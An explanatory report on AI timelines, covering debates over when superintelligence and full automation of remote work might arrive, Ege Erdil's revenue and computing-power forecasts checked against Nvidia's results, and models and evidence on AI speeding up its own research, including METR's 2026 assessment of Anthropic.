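# Is superintelligence decades away? The pace of AI progress and the slow spread of technology into institutions

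## What is said to be decades away

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by two groups of writers with opposing views, reports that major AI companies claim they will automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Many researchers and economists think these dates are far too early. Their view, in short, is that superintelligence is decades away.

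People who say superintelligence is decades away may mean that nobody will be able to build it for a long time, or that firms, hospitals, courts and power grids will need decades to absorb AI, however good it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the second claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. Their best-known opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027*, an illustrative scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years.

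In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Transformative effects are changes to output, work or power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Other writers define these terms differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its consequences alone, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet OpenAI's definition in a laboratory before it had changed anything outside,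 but it would not meet Karnofsky's until it had caused a change of that size.

These terms are vague but still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but the idea of being inside it helped them plan the climb.

### Three dates

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Some time later, organisations build it into products and routines that many people use. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast when the system will exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on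 labour until 2045 may both be right.

Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, disagree about how soon superintelligence would transform the economy once it is built. Ruth expects a laboratory to build a superintelligent system in 2031, most large organisations to do serious work with it by about 2048, and output per person to leave its old trend around 2065. She is very confident about 2031 and much less sure about 2065. Omar has no firm view about when anyone will build such a system, and neither 2035 nor 2080 would surprise him. But he is sure that wide use would follow within a year and a transformed economy within three. If asked whether superintelligence is decades away, Ruth would say no and Omar would say perhaps. Ruth expects the economy to look much the same three years after the system exists, while Omar expects it to be unrecognisable. News of a laboratory breakthrough could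 move Omar's date for the transformed economy by decades but would hardly change Ruth's.

Weaker AI systems might transform economic output before anyone builds a superintelligence, if enough people use them for long enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this, but they give no date for superintelligence because they consider the usual concept of it incoherent.

Most published forecasts concern the first date. Kokotajlo's median for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. Ord stresses how little this median conveys by itself, since Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord's own median, 2038, is for a different event, the arrival of an AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because this definition combines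 a capability with an effect, his date is hard to compare with Kokotajlo's.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is weak evidence about how long diffusion takes, because the two medians do not show by themselves why they differ. Sarma and colleagues come close to treating the gap as an estimate of diffusion time when they explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere in the same review, they cite it as an example of how strongly the wording of a question affects the answers.

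### From invention to diffusion

Several steps separate the existence of a capability from its effects, and each has a name in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* for developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* for developing products and applications from those methods. *Deployment* makes a capability available in a product. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use it. *Diffusion* is the process by which adoption spreads and deepens across a society.

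Suppose a university group trains a neural network that finds lung tumours in scans more reliably than the average radiologist. This is an invention, and the evidence for it is a score on a fixed set of images. A company then turns the network into software that a hospital could buy. The software accepts files from several makes of scanner, marks the suspicious region and warns when an image is too poor to judge. This is innovation, and it may take longer than the invention did. Deployment is when the company switches the feature on for its customers, which takes almost no effort if the software already runs in the cloud.

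Adoption starts when a hospital board signs a contract for software that reads scans, or when a single radiologist begins to look at the software's marks before she writes her report. Diffusion is the accumulation of such decisions over years, as more hospitals use the software and each gives it more of the work. At first radiologists use it for a second opinion on doubtful scans. Later it reads every scan first, and they see only the ones it flags. By then the hospital has reorganised its shifts, a court or legislature has settled who is liable for a missed tumour, and insurers have agreed on a price. Even so, patients live longer only if surgeons and clinics can treat the extra tumours the software finds.

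Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each step with a different measure: methods with benchmarks, products with "uplift studies" of how much a tool helps its users, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. Benchmark scores can therefore reach a record in the same month that measured productivity stays flat.

Radiology also provides a famous example of skipped steps. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He drew a conclusion about the labour market from a prediction about invention. Narayanan points out that the profession is projected to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat the machines. Those projections are only forecasts,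 and one profession is not enough to draw conclusions about the others, but it is easy to repeat Hinton's error whenever doing well on a test is treated as equivalent to doing a job.

People most often mistake deployment for diffusion. In their 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, though hundreds of millions of people had access. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which fits less well with the view that diffusion is slow. The obstacle in this case was having to choose the model from a menu, and a change to the product removed it at once. Obstacles such as liability law or hospital staffing may be harder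 to remove.

### What late-2026 models can do

The case for slow diffusion is compatible with capable models, and those of late 2026 are capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks a model's "50% time horizon", the time people take to complete software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the figure for leading models has lately doubled about every four months, and that METR added far longer tasks to the set in November 2026. The METR update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are also getting harder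 to measure. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate review of Anthropic's internal data, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Time horizons need careful interpretation. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are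 Wrong* (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from benchmarks imply.

### The argument in five premises

Narayanan and Kapoor present a worldview and not a proof, but the reasoning behind slow diffusion breaks down into five claims:

1. AI changes output, work or power through its use. A capability that nobody uses changes nothing.
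2. Earlier technologies of comparable importance, such as electricity, took decades to spread through the economy.
3. The causes of that delay, among them the time people need to learn, reorganise and change the law, apply to AI as well.
4. Physical limits, such as the time it takes to run an experiment or put up a building, bind even very capable systems.
5. Greater capability will not remove these limits, whether social or physical.

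If all five claims hold, transformative effects will arrive decades after the capability that makes them possible. None of the claims is about when superintelligence will be built. The first three are enough to produce a long delay with AI like today's, and the last two extend the delay to far more capable systems. Without the fifth, the delay might last only until some AI became good enough to shorten it.

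Narayanan and Kapoor accept the whole list. They write in the restatement that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. They therefore don't count a disappointing new model as support for their position, or a breakthrough as an objection to it. They allow that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems, which then help more.

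The AI Futures Project accepts much of this list. In the Asterisk statement, both groups say that diffusion will stay fairly gradual until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do faster and more cheaply. They therefore largely agree on the second and third premises up to that point. The AI Futures Project accepts the first premise in a narrower form. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) names AI laboratories, governments and the military as the users who matter most, so large effects would require use but not widespread use. On the fourth premise, the project concedes that robots and refitted factories face higher barriers, but does not think these are insurmountable. It rejects the fifth because it expects superintelligent systems to help their owners overcome the remaining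 obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

Sarma and colleagues take a position between these two. They cite research estimates that the gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. But they warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software can reach its users almost instantly and a capable enough system might make its own deployment easier.

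Narayanan and Kapoor seem to concede part of the fifth premise, which looks decisive. They agree in the joint statement that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. This is consistent with their position because they do not believe that anyone can produce strong AGI in a laboratory. They think a system that matches top people at real jobs would have to learn from long contact with the real world, at the world's pace. On this view, heavy use comes before the capability as well as after it, so Ruth's first date would move later and partly close the gap with her last. Their opponents think that AI research can be automated inside a company, with little contact with the outside world, and that the rest follows.

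Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median estimate for the full automation of remote work. A person could accept a date that late and still reject all five premises.

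## Dating full automation from revenue and computing power

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated when AI would fully automate remote work, meaning every job that people can do through a computer. He reached a median of 2045 in two ways, one based on revenue and the other on computing power, and gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. His timeline was long by the standards of AI researchers but short by those of economists such as William Nordhaus, who thought transformative AI might be more than a century away.

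People who expect automation within a few years often point to AI's progress over the past five, but Erdil objects that they seldom say which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could do, and labour's share of US income has moved so slowly that its trend would put automation a century or more away. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the chip designer publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to both AI laboratories and large technology companies.

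### The $20 trillion threshold

To extend a revenue trend, Erdil needed to know how much revenue full automation would bring. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. Together these figures imply that such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The country produces roughly a quarter of world output, so a naive worldwide figure is $30 trillion. Erdil lowers it to $20 trillion because these jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

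If Nvidia's revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year (a geometric trend), it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it keeps growing by the same dollar amount (a linear trend), that takes centuries. Nvidia had added roughly $20 billion of annualised revenue (one quarter's revenue times four) every quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would need about a thousand quarters. Erdil considers the linear trend too pessimistic and the geometric one too optimistic, so he draws a curve between them. On his curve, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% on the linear trend.

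Nvidia needed about seven doublings to reach the threshold, and the time they take depends on how quickly growth slows. If the first takes a year and growth never slows, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% at each doubling, they take 1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, a total of 26 years. On the linear path, they take 127 years.

Erdil's multi-decade forecast depends on how sharply growth slows, although he writes that the exact figure of 30% does not matter because any slowdown at all would produce such a forecast. If growth slows by 15% with each doubling, the same seven doublings take only 12 years. They take two decades only if growth slows by about 25% each time. The threshold also matters more when growth slows. Halving it to $10 trillion brings the date forward by about a year under geometric growth, but by more on Erdil's curve, where the last doubling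 is the longest.

He expects a slowdown because of the history of the internet. By his figures, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year through the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has doubled at most twice since then after inflation. He thinks AI will eventually depart from this pattern, because broad automation would enlarge the economy and pay for more chips, but only once much of the economy is already automated. He gives about a 10% chance to the main alternative, in which automated software research alone produces a burst of progress within the next decade.

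### Nvidia's accounts since the forecast

NVIDIA's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, half a year before Erdil's article, and $57.0 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). A year later it was $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

The linear trend adds $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, which is $5 billion of quarterly revenue. Over the eight quarters from October 2024, quarterly revenue would therefore rise from $35.1 billion to 35.1 + (8 × 5), or about $75 billion. For the geometric trend, $35.1 billion a quarter is about $140 billion a year, and reaching $20 trillion requires a 143-fold increase, or a little over seven doublings. To get there seven or eight years after April 2025, revenue must double every 12.6 to 14.3 months, which makes it 3.2 to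 3.8 times larger after two years. Erdil does not give a starting growth rate for his middle curve, so the range below assumes one doubling a year at the start. The lower end applies the slowdown continuously, and the upper end applies it only after each full doubling.

| Path from $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 | Implied revenue, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear | $75 billion |
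| Growth falling 30% per doubling | $100–114 billion |
| Geometric | $113–132 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than the linear trend. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, almost $20 billion more than in the previous quarter. The linear trend implied a rise of $5 billion. Revenue has doubled every 13.9 months, which is within the geometric range.

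But it is only just above the range for Erdil's curve, and the two paths are still close together after fewer than two doublings. The yearly growth rates distinguish them better. On his curve, growth should have slowed in the second year, but it rose from 62% to 103%. He expected a slowdown partly because Nvidia's quarterly reports already showed growth rates falling, and that reason no longer holds.

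Nvidia's annualised revenue is now $463 billion, about 5.4 doublings short of the threshold. At the pace of the past two years, it would get there in early 2033, about when Erdil's geometric extrapolation put it. If his slowdown begins only now, with the next doubling taking a year, the date falls in the early 2040s. Two good years don't settle the matter, since the internet's doubling lasted a decade before it fell off trend. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter is also a small sign of slower growth. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) notes that the quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter just ended.

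### What chip sales measure

One reason to use revenue is that the alternatives are poor. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls predicting job automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed, even with OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped build from realistic job tasks. A company that keeps paying for AI has at least judged it worth the money.

Nvidia, though, sells mostly to companies other than those whose work AI is doing. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue last quarter, and they buy chips because they expect demand. This spending can run far ahead of use. Erdil himself estimates that buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, when the whole AI industry was earning perhaps a few tens of billions a year. Nvidia's revenue therefore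 reflects investors' confidence in future automation at least as much as automation itself. Nvidia also held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October 2026, and if one of those companies buys its chips, part of the revenue is Nvidia's own money.

The $20 trillion threshold also equates AI revenue with the wages of the people AI replaces. Competition among AI companies could push the price of automated work far below those wages, so all remote work might be automated while AI revenue was still a few trillion dollars. Erdil's threshold can't be met until customers are paying for AI on an enormous scale, and a system that could do every remote job might exist in a laboratory for years before then. He has therefore estimated when remote work will have been automated, which may be later than when it could be automated.

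### Computing power and human brains

Erdil's other calculation uses computing power, so it does not depend on prices in the same way. The unit is floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic. Erdil assigns 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to a human brain, which gives roughly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together supplied about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million brains.

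If computing keeps getting cheaper at its present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, enough for the world's data centres to run at about 10²⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the total for human brains. Erdil considers 20 years a reasonable default estimate of when AI work will overtake human work in economic importance.

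The comparison only makes sense if AI needs at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. Erdil bases this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle most with the things people find easy, because evolution has had so long to perfect those abilities. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at extended research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. He expects computers' advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the remaining tasks.

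In a podcast conversation, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, say they expect machines to match chess skill much more easily than skills that vary little among people, such as assembling furniture or changing a plan when circumstances change. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software progress combined to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Such a wide range of ability among people suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess, whereas almost everyone can do the everyday tasks.

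The most uncertain inputs are the computing power of a brain, the efficiency of AI software compared with a brain, and the world's willingness to spend $10 trillion a year. Erdil calls the spending figure generous and says it is unclear whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than people do. A tenfold error in any one of these would move the date by only four or five years, because growth from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ in 20 years means a doubling about every 16 months. Several errors in the same direction would move it much further.

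Erdil argues that AI will need as much computing power as the people who now do remote work, but his calculation counts the brains of everyone on Earth, including farmers and small children. If one person in ten does remote work, counting only those people would make his date for full automation four or five years earlier.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar forecast by estimating when the computing power available to train an AI would match requirements derived largely from the human brain. Sarma and colleagues report that her median was around 2050, and that the same approach with newer data on spending and efficiency gives a central date around 2030. Erdil's forecast uses the computing power needed to run AI workers, not to train them, so newer data would not necessarily move it as much.

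Erdil supports the comparison with brains by looking at AI revenue. In early 2025 the world's data centres held the equivalent of a few million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and AI revenue per H100 was about $10,000 a year, close to world output per person. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly his estimate for a human brain, so AI revenue per brain's worth of computing power was about equal to what an average person produces. He adds that revenue per H100 had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, despite large gains in capability, and he would not be surprised to see it fall by 2030.

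Nvidia's later results cannot settle whether revenue per chip has stayed flat. They record spending on chips, but the computing power in service grows faster than sales whenever a new chip does more for the same money. A proper test would divide AI companies' revenue by a current count of chips, measured in H100 equivalents. Even if the result were flat, Erdil's reading of it might be wrong, because AI could be getting more useful while competition passed the benefit on to customers.

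### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project has since moved its forecast much further. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the Substack writer thezvi, quotes the latest version, which followed METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. The other dates in the table, apart from Erdil's, come from Sarma and colleagues.

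| Event | Who forecast it, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all parts of AI research | Kokotajlo and colleagues, late 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI can automate all white-collar work | Kokotajlo and colleagues, late 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | mid-2028 |
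| A system passes Metaculus's fixed criteria for AGI | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| AI has effects comparable to those of a "technology of the century" | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | by 2040 |
| AI fully automates remote work | Ege Erdil, April 2025 | about 2045 |
| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
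| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Much of the spread in dates arises because the forecasts are about different events. The event forecast for mid-2028 requires no change outside a single AI company. Metaculus has to use criteria it can check, which Sarma and colleagues think makes them easier to meet and its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. The expert panel was forecasting effects, which could be very large even if no system could do all remote work. Grace and colleagues' 2047 date is almost the same as Erdil's, but it covers every task, including physical ones, which is a harder achievement. If they had used the same definition as Erdil, the surveyed researchers would probably have given an earlier date than he did.

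Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, records their medians as 4, 13 and 40 years. Erdil attributed most of his extra years to doubt about forecasting AI mainly from growth in computing power. He gave a 50% chance that a model of this kind would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. In the other half of cases he saw no clear path to AGI, so he assumed the long wait typical of technologies that nobody yet knows how to build. Three more years of progress from larger models and more computing power should have raised that 50%, though how much is a matter of judgment.

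Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model put superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported. Within a year, the group gave up to a 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that several moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Survey results have shifted too, with AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moving 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding, from limited data, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when someone asks them,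 and Erdil's 20 years is in the middle of that range.

Erdil's estimate also shortened, from 40 years in 2023 to about 30 in the conversation with Barnett and about 20 in his article. He appears to have published no new median since April 2025. He and his fellow forecaster Tamay Besiroglu have founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel, who interviewed them in April 2025, describes both as expecting 2045 or later. But Erdil told Barnett that the most informative recent evidence for him was that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted. By that standard, Nvidia's revenue over the last two years should shorten his estimate again.

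Erdil attributes nearly all of the delay to developing the capability, rather than to slow diffusion afterward. When he told Barnett that remote work was about 30 years from automation, he expected sustained economic growth above 5% a year only about five years after that. He and the AI Futures Project disagree most about automating AI research. The project expects AI to take over this work in 2027, while Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general.

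## Whether AI can speed up its own development

If AI takes over AI research and makes it faster, past rates of progress become a poor guide to future dates. A milestone that is 20 years away at the old pace, about as long as Erdil's median wait for automated remote work, would be ten years away if AI doubled the pace once. If the pace kept doubling, so that the first year brought two years' worth of progress, the second year four and the third eight, the milestone would arrive in less than three and a half years. Erdil and the AI Futures Project give such different dates mainly because they disagree about whether this will happen.

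AI speeding up its own development is called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term loosely. In a September 2026 guest essay, Naam distinguishes five meanings. In the mildest, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, AI becomes more autonomous, but each improvement is still harder to find than the last. Only the fifth is a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. Naam accepts that AI already helps researchers and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this would become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

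### When progress feeds on itself

A short equation shows what separates a runaway loop from an ordinary one. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the effort that goes into research. Then

growth rate of S = k × S^(−β) × R^λ

where k is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is probably lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

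While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software can still improve steadily, but each year's improvement takes more researchers than the last. Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. R is then proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

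The table shows how long software would take to double in quality, and then double again, if the first doubling took a year. The values of λ and β are invented. The last row adds a limit on computing power.

| Case | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| λ = 0.3, β = 0.5 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |
| λ = 0.7, β = 0.5, with a fixed stock of chips | 12, 13.3, 14.8, 16.4 |

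In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that, under the equation, infinitely many would occur in less than eight years. That is impossible in a real system because there must be a limit to what software can get out of a chip. But even a few years on that path would produce a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress without matching growth in hardware.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from historical data. When progress is steady, the two effects in the equation cancel out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort and software quality both double every year, the ratio is 1, which is exactly the threshold. If effort has to quadruple for each doubling of quality, the ratio is one half and the loop would die down. Both quantities are hard to measure because neither a company's research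 effort nor the quality of its software has an agreed unit.

### The need for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a laboratory that doubles its number of AI researchers does not thereby get more chips. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs like these in what they call the Cobb-Douglas form:

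R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the importance of labour. If AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips is fixed, R grows only in proportion to S^α. Growth then accelerates only if α × λ exceeds β. With α at one half, the exponents in the first row of the table no longer meet this condition, because α × λ is 0.35 and β is 0.5. Growth then slows, as in the last row, instead of exploding.

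This form may be too optimistic, because it assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing chips. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing time, adding AI researchers won't get more ideas tested once the chips are in constant use. The form may also be too pessimistic, because better software could let the same chips run more experiments, especially if lessons from small models carry over to large ones. A company can also buy more chips, but progress then depends partly on the supply of chips and electricity.

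Estimates from early 2026 implied that these limits were severe. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from training models with more computing power and spending more on data. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that if AI helped a company as much as having all its staff work four times as fast, progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

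Measures of individual output are therefore weak evidence, by themselves, of the pace of a whole company. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, this would make each researcher more than twice as productive. In the Cobb-Douglas form, someone who had spent half her time coding would become 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

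### Sceptical estimates

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If the strength of the loop means λ/β in the equation above, the ratio would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and an explosion needs more than 1.

Part of Naam's case rests on how little research AI can do alone. OpenAI has published data on how often its models complete its own research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the figure for July 2026 alone was no higher than the figure for the first seven months of the year. Based on benchmark scores, he would have expected about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July.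 He grants that the kinds of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for this to explain.

A research project requires many such steps in a row. An AI with an 86% chance of getting each quarter-hour of work right would get ten in a row right only 22% of the time. It would do much better if it could notice and repair its own mistakes, so the actual success rate depends on how often it can do that without a person's help.

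The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at costs instead. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely without ruling it out. Rising costs show that β is greater than zero, which both sides can accept, but the loop dies down only if β is greater than λ. Research spending also pays for chips as well as salaries, and automation would directly cut only labour costs. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors take a similar position, that the feedback is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

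Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR, which had access to unreleased Anthropic models, reached a different conclusion two months later.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of its findings. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staffing data, surveys, and internal documents on research AI had done autonomously. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

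The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the company's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled also draws on non-public evidence.

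This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, published without the newest of these data, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

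The result also depends on METR's choices, and the lowest estimate would leave hardly anything to explain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories.

METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up because the index consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

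#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In Redwood Research's conversion, that requires a labour speed-up of nearly four times, which Redwood had considered very unlikely. AI may help Anthropic's staff more than outsiders expected, a shortage of chips may hold back research less than Redwood assumed, or the index may exaggerate the progress.

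In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Other explanations fit the early part of the period better. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025. The jump to Mythos Preview came a few months later, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* equates it to a rise in the 50% time horizon from about 12 hours to 87 within two months. But it also quotes Anthropic's statement that the advances behind the model came without significant help from AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises chance and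 extra training compute as possible causes. One good idea from human researchers can also speed up progress for a while without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models.

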